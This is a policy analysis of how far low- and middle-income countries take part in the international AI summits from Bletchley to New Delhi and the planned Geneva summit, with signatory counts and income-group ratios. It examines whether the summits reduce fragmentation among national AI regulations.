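# Low- and Middle-Income Countries in International AI Governance, and Whether AI Summits Prevent Regulatory Silos

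## The forums, the countries and the claim to be tested

Governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023. Britain hosted the first, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Over the same period, the United Nations, several groups of countries and the bodies that write technical standards have also taken up AI. Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) hold most of the world's people, and how much say they have in these forums is disputed. Many people hope that meeting regularly will keep governments from each writing AI rules in isolation, which would force developers to start compliance work again in every country, but this hope is also disputed.

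### The forums

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park, a country house about 50 miles north-west of London, and is sometimes called the London summit. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo, a Swiss public news service, reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

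The summit series has no founding treaty and no fixed membership. Its main product is the declaration, which governments endorse but which does not legally bind them. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments promised to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They also recognised that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left each government free to write whatever kind of law it liked. The New Delhi declaration is also voluntary. A draft on file at the Council of the EU, where the European Union's member governments meet, contains the phrase "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the adopted version as a set of voluntary principles.

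The G7 is a group of rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union (EU) also takes part, but no LMIC is a member. The G7's main work on AI is the Hiroshima Process of 2023, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects data and drafts policy advice for its members. Most of its members are rich, but they also include Colombia, Mexico and Türkiye. Its AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are a recommendation, so a government that adheres to them makes a political promise but takes on no legal duty. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere, as Brazil and Egypt have.

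The G20's members include the large LMICs (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye), and the African Union joined in 2023. G20 leaders issue declarations, which also have no legal force. In 2019 they welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text. This was an early case of China and India endorsing text from an organisation to which neither belongs.

Only the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has written a treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is not yet in force. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must first ratify it, or formally agree to be bound by it. In October 2026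 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state and so does not count towards the three. Eight of the 21 signatories are LMICs, all in eastern or south-eastern Europe or the Caucasus. No country in Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia has signed.

Even a party that ratifies the convention has considerable discretion, because it can choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them through its AI Act. Norway has said it will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures".

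Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, and each member has one vote in the General Assembly, so LMICs form a large majority there. The Assembly's resolutions on AI, including one adopted by consensus in 2024, are non-binding recommendations. The UN has since added a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported.

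These are only the best-known forums. *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), by the human-rights group Global Partners Digital, counted more than fifty active international initiatives on AI in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Nearly a quarter of them were within the UN system. Only two of the state-led initiatives, the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act, sought to set binding rules across borders. The AI Act is the law of one bloc, but foreign companies that sell there must obey it, and its influence on other countries' laws is part of what scholars call the Brussels effect. Actors from Europe and the United States led most of the important initiatives.

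There are many forums, and most make no binding rules. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds it paradoxical that the frameworks multiply while only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main ones. Companies and civil-society groups are present in many forums, but on Natorski's account governments still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and how to carry it out. Statehood therefore gives an LMIC a standing that no company has, but this helps little in a forum to which it does not belong or cannot afford to send people.

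### Which countries count

An LMIC is a country in one of the World Bank's three lowest income groups. The Bank sorts economies by gross national income per head, which is roughly the average amount a country's residents earn in a year. The thresholds below, from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), apply until the end of June 2027.

| Income group | Income per head in 2025 | Examples |
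|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Rwanda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Türkiye |
| High | more than $14,375 | Chile, United Arab Emirates, United States |

The category is very broad. In the World Bank's lists for the previous year, 129 economies fell into the three lower groups and 87 into the high-income group, and only 25 of the 129 were low-income. Average income per head also does not measure a country's size. India and Nepal share an income group, yet India has about 1.4 billion people, a large software industry and has hosted a summit. China develops frontier AI and can make rules that foreign companies have to take seriously. Neither Rwanda, which was at Bletchley, nor Nepal, which was not, has comparable influence. A statement that "LMICs took part" may therefore mean that China,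 India and Brazil took part, so it is worth asking each time which countries the term refers to.

Membership of the income groups also changes, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with development. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six countries that rose a group in July 2026. Viet Nam moved up through years of export growth. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census found fewer people than earlier estimates, which raised its income per head, and Jordan moved up after its statisticians revised the size of its economy upward by nearly 10%. Reclassifying China could matter far more for AI diplomacy. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* puts China's income per head at $14,230, just $145 below the line. If China crosses it, the LMICs will formally lose their strongest AI power, with no change in which countries take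 part in AI negotiations.

"Global South" and "Global Majority" are political labels with no income test, so they give different counts from a classification by income. Chile, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all attended Bletchley, are high-income countries that many writers would place in the Global South. Ukraine, by contrast, is an LMIC that few people would call part of the Global South.

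### Silos, fragmentation and interoperability

Suppose a company has written a program that scores loan applications and wants to sell it in three countries. Country A asks for a written risk file with error rates by age and sex. Country B asks for a test on data that its own regulator holds, and Country C asks for an audit by a locally licensed firm. No regulator accepts work that the company did for another. If each job takes eight weeks, the company spends 24 weeks proving much the same thing three times. Each country's rules are a regulatory silo, because its government made them without regard to the others' rules and meeting one set does not help a developer meet the next. A company short of time may skip the smallest market, which is one reason silos could hurt small LMICs more than large ones.

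If the three regulators agree on a common test and accept one report of its results, the total falls from 24 weeks to 14. The laws still differ, and the company may need another two weeks in each country for local requirements, which the 14 weeks include. Rules that differ but allow this are interoperable. Convergence, by contrast, means that the laws themselves become more alike, for example if Country C rewrites its law over the years until it resembles Country A's. Functional equivalence means that different legal tools produce much the same result. Country A might rely on a statute, Country B on the conditions in a bank's licence and Country C on the threat of lawsuits, and all three might lead banks to check for unfair treatment. Borrowers would have similar protection, but the company would still fill in three sets of forms.

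*Interoperability in AI Governance* (Onikepe, 2024) notes that "interoperability" has no agreed meaning in governance. It cites a broader definition from the Policy Network on AI, a UN expert group, which covers tools and mechanisms, the activities of the various parties and their connections, and agreed ways to communicate. By that standard almost any regular meeting, including a summit, would count as interoperability, and the claim that summits produce it would be true by definition. With the narrower sense, the claim could prove false. The narrower sense also matches the practical steps raised at an Oxford workshop the paper describes, such as joint safety testing and mutual recognition of certificates.

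Interoperability appears in the summits' own texts. In the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), national leaders recognise "the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks". The ten countries that signed it alongside the EU are all high-income. A day later a larger group of ministers, several from LMICs, endorsed a different text with the more modest aim of interoperability "across AI safety activity". The ministers also asked for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. Such methods are needed because a fairness test built on borrowers in one country can easily miss discrimination by caste or language in another. Some differences between national rules are therefore worth keeping, and the problem is the duplicated work they create.

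Fragmentation is the wider condition in which rules, standards or forums multiply without fitting together, and one kind can increase without the others. Forums fragment when many initiatives compete for the same few diplomats. Laws fragment when legislatures impose conflicting duties. Technical standards, the detailed specifications of how to test or document a system, can fragment even under similar laws, as when two statutes both require "robustness" but two regulators measure it differently. Overlapping forums do not always lead to conflicting laws, because they often share the same text, as the OECD and the G20 did. A new summit series adds another forum, even if it later brings laws closer together.

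### The claim in four links

If summits do prevent silos, the effect has to travel some distance from the conference hall. Four things have to happen:

1. The right countries attend.
2. Those countries shape the text.
3. The text leads to shared tests or technical standards.
4. National law follows.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any single link in it. If each link had a 70% chance of holding once the one before it had held, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. The 70% is only for illustration, and nobody has measured the real figures. Silos could also shrink with little help from the summits. Companies might adopt a common test that no law requires, or a parliament might copy the EU's Act without considering any summit. Rich countries might also write a text among themselves that poorer ones later adopt. That could reduce silos while LMICs had no say at all,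 so a reduction in silos would not show that LMICs had influence.

The evidence for the first link is the lists of participants and signatories, which should be kept separate because a country can attend a summit without signing. Which countries are the "right" ones depends on the summit's purpose. To prevent silos among the rules that bind large developers, a summit needs the governments with big markets or frontier companies. It needs many more countries if the aim is to give a fair say to the people who live with the technology.

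The second link is harder for outsiders to observe. Good evidence would be successive drafts, a proposal traceable to a particular delegation, or a participant's account of the negotiations. Wording that favours developing countries is weak evidence, because any delegation could have proposed it. For example, the Bletchley text welcomes policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, but either a British or a Kenyan official could have written that line.

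Evidence for the third link must be a named test, form or standard that at least two governments use or accept, with a record tying it to a summit. Plans are not enough. The ministers at Seoul said they planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, so the evidence would be the datasets and guidelines themselves. Scope also matters, because the Bletchley agenda dealt with frontier AI, and success there would not have helped the company with the loan-scoring program.

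National law is the last link, and an effect there is the hardest to show. A statute that mentions a summit shows that its drafters knew of the declaration, but not that the declaration changed the law. To show an effect, one would want a provision that changed after the summit, a legislative record that gives the summit or its products as a reason, and some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway through domestic politics, the OECD or imitation of the EU. A comparison with similar countries that did not attend would help. The new provision would also have to save developers work, for instance by accepting a test report from abroad, because a law can endorse international cooperation and still require developers to submit separate documentation.

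## Who attended and who signed, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The evidence for the first link in that chain is mostly lists of which countries attended and which endorsed the text. Between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, the number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 90, and the number of LMICs among them from 10 to 41. The texts also changed, however, and the one with the most endorsements commits governments to very little.

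### Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November 2023

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Britain chose whom to invite, and 28 countries and the EU attended. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the participants, including the United States and China, had agreed on a declaration. Every government that attended endorsed it, so the list of countries at the end of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* shows both who attended and who endorsed. New Zealand, which is not on that list, joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year later.

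In the declaration, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology among the areas that worried them most. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies in their own countries. They also promised to bring more countries into this cooperation.

Ten of the 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit were LMICs: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Only three of Africa's 54 countries took part, and Rwanda was the only low-income country.

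The second day included a smaller, separate session on testing advanced AI. The UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, along with ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the ten LMICs that had endorsed the declaration the day before was party to this statement. China was not party to it either, although it has frontier developers of its own. A country could therefore attend the summit and endorse the declaration without being in the group that discussed how governments and companies would test the models.

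### Seoul, 21 and 22 May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit. They kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. Leaders met on 21 May and ministers on 22 May, and each session produced its own text. The leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, came from the same ten countries and the EU that had held the testing session at Bletchley, with no LMIC among them.

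The difference between the two texts matters because the smaller group kept some of the practical work to itself. In an annex to their declaration, which the Australian Department of Industry reproduces in full, the leaders said they wanted an international network on AI safety science "among key partners", whose members might share information such as the capabilities and limitations of particular models. In the main text, they promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about AI governance. An LMIC official reading both passages could fairly conclude that countries outside the key partners would be included in the conversations but would not receive the information shared within the network.

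The ministers' text had broader support, from 27 countries and the EU. Nine of the 27 were LMICs: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. The ministers named two dangers they considered severe: AI that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. They also said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe without precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Sixteen AI companies made their own safety commitments at Seoul.

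Compared with Bletchley, the ministers' list lost Brazil, China and Ireland and gained Mexico and New Zealand. The most important change was the loss of China, which attended but did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* states that China took part in person, with people from government, universities, civil society and leading companies, and joined the discussions on safety that day. It does not explain why China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland may also have attended, since the list shows only who signed.

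### Paris, 10 and 11 February 2025

France hosted the third summit and India co-chaired it, the first time an LMIC had a formal role in running one. The agenda was now much wider than frontier AI. In the summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories speak of bridging digital divides and speeding up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets for reducing poverty and improving health, education and the environment. They also favour solutions built on open AI models, which outsiders can download and adapt.

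The broader agenda had critics before the summit opened. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) noted that the French programme had tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture. They granted that this could bring in more participants, but thought it might also draw the summits into broad regulatory disputes, like those over social media, and make it less clear who should attend. They wanted advanced AI to remain the core subject because no other forum was dedicated to it. A programme that covered jobs, energy and access to computing gave the hosts no obvious reason to leave anyone out, and Paris invited far more countries than Bletchley had.

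The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) begins with "participants from over 100 countries", but these include companies, researchers and civil-society groups as well as governments. Subtracting the number of signatories from 100 would therefore not give the number of governments that declined to sign.

The number of signatories also varies between reports. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries. The Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* gave "60 signatories so far", which is consistent with those 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later counted 64. The African Union Commission is the union's executive arm, and its signature does not mean that each of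 the union's 55 members endorsed the statement.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration, while China and India did. HRD reported that a British spokesperson said it offered too little of practical use on global governance. Britain had started the summit series 15 months earlier, so its refusal embarrassed the French hosts. The two refusals also meant that the home governments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed. This matters more for a claim about regulatory silos than two missing names out of sixty would suggest, because most other countries use these developers' models.

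### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first LMIC to host one of these summits. Its government built the AI Impact Summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars, such as human capital, science, and access to AI resources. The leaders' text is dated 19 February, and News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the summit closed on the 20th.

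The United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and China had last signed the same summit text at Bletchley, since China did not sign at Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris.

Press reports give the number of endorsements as 86, 88, 89 or 91. All four figures were correct, but they count different things on different days:

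- On 21 February, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations.
- News On AIR added these together to get 88. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas.
- By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave the new total.
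- Without the two organisations, 91 becomes the 89 countries of EnterpriseAM's *New Delhi Declaration*.

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives a second, unrelated count of 89, made up of 87 countries and the two organisations. Its list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so someone probably copied it while countries were still being added. Colombia joined after those two. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. The counts below use the 90 countries.

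India had real but uneven success in getting developing countries to endorse the New Delhi text. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye, both LMICs, endorsed it. Argentina and South Africa, both G20 members, did not endorse it either, nor did Pakistan, Thailand and Viet Nam.

The text helps to explain why so many governments could accept it. Iran and Israel both endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "safety", "governance" or "regulation", although a short passage on secure and trusted AI supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks". Most of the summit's products, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful AI projects for others to copy, are introduced with "we take note of", which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that something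 exists without approving it or promising to use it.

Britain's position is hard to follow. It rejected the Paris statement for offering too little on global governance, but a year later it endorsed a text that does not mention governance. Relations with the hosts, or with Washington, may have mattered more than the wording. The lists of signatories are not enough to confirm this, but they show that a large number of endorsements is poor evidence of agreement on rules.

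### The LMIC share of the names

A fair way to compare the summits is to divide the LMIC share of signatories by the LMIC share of UN members. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the LMIC share of signatories is half the LMIC share of UN members.

The income classification here is the World Bank's for the year to June 2026, which applied when the New Delhi summit met. It put 127 UN members in the three lower income groups. The Bank had left Ethiopia and Venezuela unclassified pending better statistics. Neither is rich, so counting both as LMICs gives 129 of 193 members, or 66.8%. At Bletchley, LMICs were 10 of 28 countries, or 35.7%, which is 0.53 times their share of UN membership. Proportional representation would have required 19.

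The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation, first excluding China and India from both the signatories and the UN members, and then for low-income countries alone. The UN had 26 low-income members if Ethiopia is still counted as low-income, as it was the year before.

| Text | Countries | LMICs | LMIC share | Ratio | Ratio without China and India | Ratio for low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
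| Bletchley | 28 | 10 | 36% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Seoul, leaders | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 | 9 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| New Delhi | 90 | 41 | 46% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Paris has no row, because the sum needs one settled list of countries and the reported totals run from 58 countries to 64 signatories.

New Delhi represented LMICs better than the earlier summits did, even without counting China and India. Excluding those two countries lowers the Bletchley ratio noticeably but barely changes the New Delhi ratio, where they were only two of 41 LMICs. Still, proportional representation would have required 60 LMICs on the New Delhi list.

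There is little sign of progress for the poorest countries. Rwanda was the only low-income country at Bletchley and the only one on the ministers' list at Seoul. Ethiopia, The Gambia and Mozambique joined it in New Delhi, which raised the ratio from 0.27 to 0.33. But this rise depends entirely on including Ethiopia in the calculation. Without it, the ratio is 0.28 for Bletchley and 0.26 for New Delhi.

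Of the 64 high-income members of the UN, 49 (77%) endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 41 of the 129 LMICs (32%), including four of the 26 low-income countries. The summit was held in a developing country, had development as its main theme, and produced a text that was easy to endorse, yet a much larger share of rich countries than of poor ones endorsed it. Some of the reasons may be mundane, such as small foreign ministries with nobody assigned to AI.

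A count of countries gives Bhutan the same weight as India. LMICs look far better represented when measured by population, because the ten at Bletchley are home to more than half of all people in LMICs. Population is the better measure of whether the summits include the governments of most of humanity, but a count of countries better shows whether a typical developing-country government has any connection to the process.

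### The 118 countries outside

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from a wider count. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General formed an expert group on AI, and its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention (2022 to 2024)
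- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a club of mostly rich countries that France and Canada launched (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley declaration (2023)
- the ministers' text from Seoul (2024)

For each of the 193 UN members, the group counted how many of the seven the country was "party" to, meaning that it had endorsed the relevant text, not that it was a party in the legal sense used for treaties. Membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough by itself, so Belgium got no credit for Bletchley from the EU's presence there.

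| Initiatives a country was party to | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

So 118 of the 193 countries (61%) were party to none. Multiplying out each row and adding the results gives 211 endorsements, a mean of about 1.1 per country. The endorsements are unevenly spread. The top seven countries account for 49 of them, almost a quarter, while the median country has none.

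The gap is also regional. The countries with no involvement include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, and only one of the 23 in the Eastern European group. Every country in the group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States and Australia, was involved.

The seven countries that were party to all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. One of the initiatives is a G7 statement, so no other country could be party to more than six, and a different sample of initiatives would give a different top row. The initiatives also overlap, since the G20 took its principles from the OECD's.

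The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it also depends on which initiatives are counted. The advisory body left out regional initiatives and UN texts, including the two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024 and a recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Had it included the resolution that the Assembly adopted by consensus, the figure would have fallen to almost zero, because nearly every country would have had some involvement. The advisory body went on to recommend new UN forums, so it had some interest in a count that made the other forums look closed. Still, leaving out the UN is the right way to measure how open the other forums are, and most countries were in none of them.

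The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI added in its presentation slides that only nine of the 118 countries outside all seven initiatives were among the top 60 AI nations. The other 51 leading countries were party to at least one initiative. This is fairly good news for preventing silos, but it gives the 118 countries no more of a say.

Of the 118 countries that were party to none of the seven initiatives in the sample, 29 have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Counting it as an eighth initiative would reduce the number party to none to 89, or 46% of UN members, and raise the mean number of initiatives per country to about 1.6 out of eight. Adding Paris as well could reduce the 89 further but not increase it.

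Fourteen of the newcomers are in the Asia-Pacific group, including Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka and several Central Asian states, so much of the change comes from India's neighbourhood and the surrounding area. Seven are in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only eight are African, and 40 of Africa's 54 countries still have no involvement.

These 29 countries also joined by endorsing the least demanding of the texts, the one from New Delhi. Kenya called for thresholds for dangerous AI when it endorsed the ministers' statement at Seoul, while Nepal, which endorsed only the New Delhi text, took note of some voluntary platforms. The advisory body's method would give each country one point. A signature is even weaker evidence of influence for Bangladesh, Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which added their names after the text was final.

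### Geneva, 21 and 22 June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. President Guy Parmelin announced this in New Delhi at a session with the leaders of India and Brazil and called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, which would make India the only LMIC among the first six hosts.

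The 2027 summit will be held at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has set two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority brings safety back into the programme by name after its absence from the New Delhi text, though it now appears alongside other aims. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the particle-physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of preparations. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost around six million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or political results.

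The plans most relevant to LMICs concern participation. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the summit's dates at a UN meeting with participants from more than 170 countries. He said that Switzerland wanted to give weight to everyone's involvement in AI, including that of developing countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) also reports that he wanted closer connections between the bodies that write norms, the science and the practical uses of AI. A series of events called Road to Geneva will precede the summit, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes it as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

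Geneva has one practical advantage over the earlier venues. Most countries, including many poor ones, already keep diplomats there for the UN, so a small government could take part without paying for a delegation to travel. In its announcements so far, Switzerland has described the aim as "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", but it has not named the countries it will invite or committed to producing a declaration for them to sign.

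## Who decides the invitations, the agenda and the text

No rule governs whom the host of an AI summit invites, so Switzerland can keep its guest list open. The host also chooses the themes and makes the final decision on what the summit produces. An LMIC that wants to change the wording of a declaration therefore depends first on the host and then on its own officials, who have to do most of the negotiating before ministers arrive.

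### How a summit is made

The memo by Velasco and colleagues had a workshop that included organisers of the earlier summits, so its account of the process is fairly well informed. So far, the host has typically decided whom to invite. The memo says that Britain's guests at Bletchley Park all returned for the ministers' day at Seoul. This cannot be exactly right, because Mexico and New Zealand signed the ministers' text. But it suggests that Brazil attended and, like China, did not sign. For Paris, the French government expected more than 90 countries.

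The host controls the agenda in much the same way. It usually consults technical experts and other interested parties but makes the final decision, and according to the memo, each summit has largely followed its host's national priorities. The choice of host is also informal. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the series has no central secretariat and no transparent process for selecting hosts. When they wrote in March 2026, the United Arab Emirates had announced that it would co-host the 2027 summit and host the 2028 one, but nobody had confirmed this.

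Officials negotiate the declaration in advance, so by the time ministers meet, they can endorse the text or decline to, but it is usually too late to rewrite it. In summit diplomacy, this work usually falls to each leader's personal representative, known as a sherpa, and a few specialists. At Bletchley, for example, Britain published the declaration on the first day of a two-day meeting, with every participating government already behind it. A draft of the New Delhi text also reached the Council of the EU, where 27 governments could examine it together.

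Threatening not to sign a summit declaration gives only some countries leverage. After the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris, a host has good reason to find out in advance what the US government will accept. It has much less reason to ask Nepal, because few people would notice if Nepal didn't sign. This difference in bargaining power is probably a bigger problem for small LMICs than any rule of procedure, and better procedures would not remove it.

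Velasco and colleagues describe several levels of involvement: a country can attend and observe, contribute to the discussions, or help negotiate the final text. A country's signature does not show how involved it was.

### Where a small delegation loses influence

If the host sends out a new draft on Thursday and wants comments by Monday, a large foreign ministry can have a lawyer, an AI specialist and a trade official compare it with the previous draft over the weekend. In a small ministry, one person may cover AI, telecommunications and cybercrime, and may need the consent of three other ministries before proposing a change. If that takes a week, the comments arrive after the other governments have moved on to the next draft.

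Language adds to the problem. A diplomat working in a third language can easily mistake "we take note of" for polite support. A colleague who has negotiated twenty such texts in English would know that the phrase doesn't express support and might ask for "we commit to" instead.

A small delegation does not have enough people to cover a whole summit. The New Delhi programme had seven pillars. If their sessions ran at the same time, a delegation of two could follow two of them, or only one while the other official accompanied the minister. The site was also very large. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) reports that Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people, and that some delegates flagged down buggies to get between events. A rich country can send more staff, but a poor one may be unable to afford the flight, hotel and often visa for each extra specialist, so it may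 rely on a generalist from the nearest embassy. That official may be an excellent diplomat but will struggle to judge whether a proposed test for dangerous capabilities makes sense.

Hickok and colleagues describe some of these difficulties from experience, though mainly for civil-society groups and academics. The summits have no standard way to collect contributions or combine them into a result, which leads to what they call last-minute engagement. India did more than the earlier hosts to open up its summit. It set up working groups, accredited events beforehand and put civil-society sessions on the main programme. But it did not admit civil society on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Hickok and colleagues conclude that India set the terms of inclusion itself instead of negotiating them.

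They have an interest in this conclusion, since they campaign for a larger role for such groups and ran a side event for more than 400 people in New Delhi. Their evidence also applies only partly to governments, which, unlike these groups, can refuse to sign. Still, an unpredictable calendar and unclear procedures are bad for anyone with few staff, and a small foreign ministry is closer in this respect to a campaign group than to the US State Department.

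A secretariat would help with some of this. Velasco and colleagues recommend a small core team that stays in place from one summit to the next, partly to preserve institutional memory, and note that more formal structures could reduce the administrative burden on countries with limited resources. But they also recommend technical and ministerial meetings between the annual summits, which would give governments more chances to influence the work but would also give a two-person AI office more trips to pay for and more drafts to read.

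Geneva is convenient for governments that already have diplomats there, but a researcher from Nairobi has to find the money for a flight and a Swiss hotel. Hickok and colleagues fear that, without dedicated efforts, participation from the Global Majority could fall in Geneva, especially among civil society and academics.

### What changed when India hosted

If the host has this much control, the text from the first summit in an LMIC should differ noticeably from earlier ones, and it does differ in its choice of subjects.

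| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Serious risks from frontier AI | Spreading the benefits of AI |
| Access to computing | No specific provision | Wider access to AI resources and infrastructure |
| Skills | Support for AI capacity in developing countries | Human capital as one of seven pillars |
| Sovereignty | Allowance for "national circumstances" | An explicit theme |
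| Safety | Shared research and risk-based national policies | A short passage on secure and trusted AI |

The changes on computing, skills and sovereignty match what many developing countries want. A university in Dhaka, for example, cannot train a large model without access to thousands of specialised processors. Hickok and colleagues report that the New Delhi text was widely welcomed for its attention to access, sovereignty and locally relevant innovation, but they criticise it for neglecting human rights and for having no mechanism to track whether governments keep their voluntary commitments.

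India changed the subject of the declaration but secured no firm promises on the new subject. Other governments only noted the charter on access to AI, so a ministry cannot use it to obtain processors. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, but its signatories at least agreed to build a shared understanding of particular risks.

"Sovereignty" also has more than one meaning. For India it means reducing its dependence on American and Chinese technology, and Chatham House describes models shown in New Delhi that were trained on Indian data and hosted on an Indian cloud. Hickok and colleagues note that the White House and American AI companies increasingly use the same word to promote their own products over Chinese ones, and warn that the Global Majority could end up renting models from large technology companies. The word is easy to agree on because a government that builds its own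 model and one that rents an American model on a local server can both call the result sovereign.

It is harder to say how much of the change was due to India. The agenda had already widened at Seoul and Paris, so the move towards development began before an LMIC was the main host. The Paris text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, still kept some of the risk agenda. Its signatories promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue their work on transparency. New Delhi dropped the word "risk" altogether.

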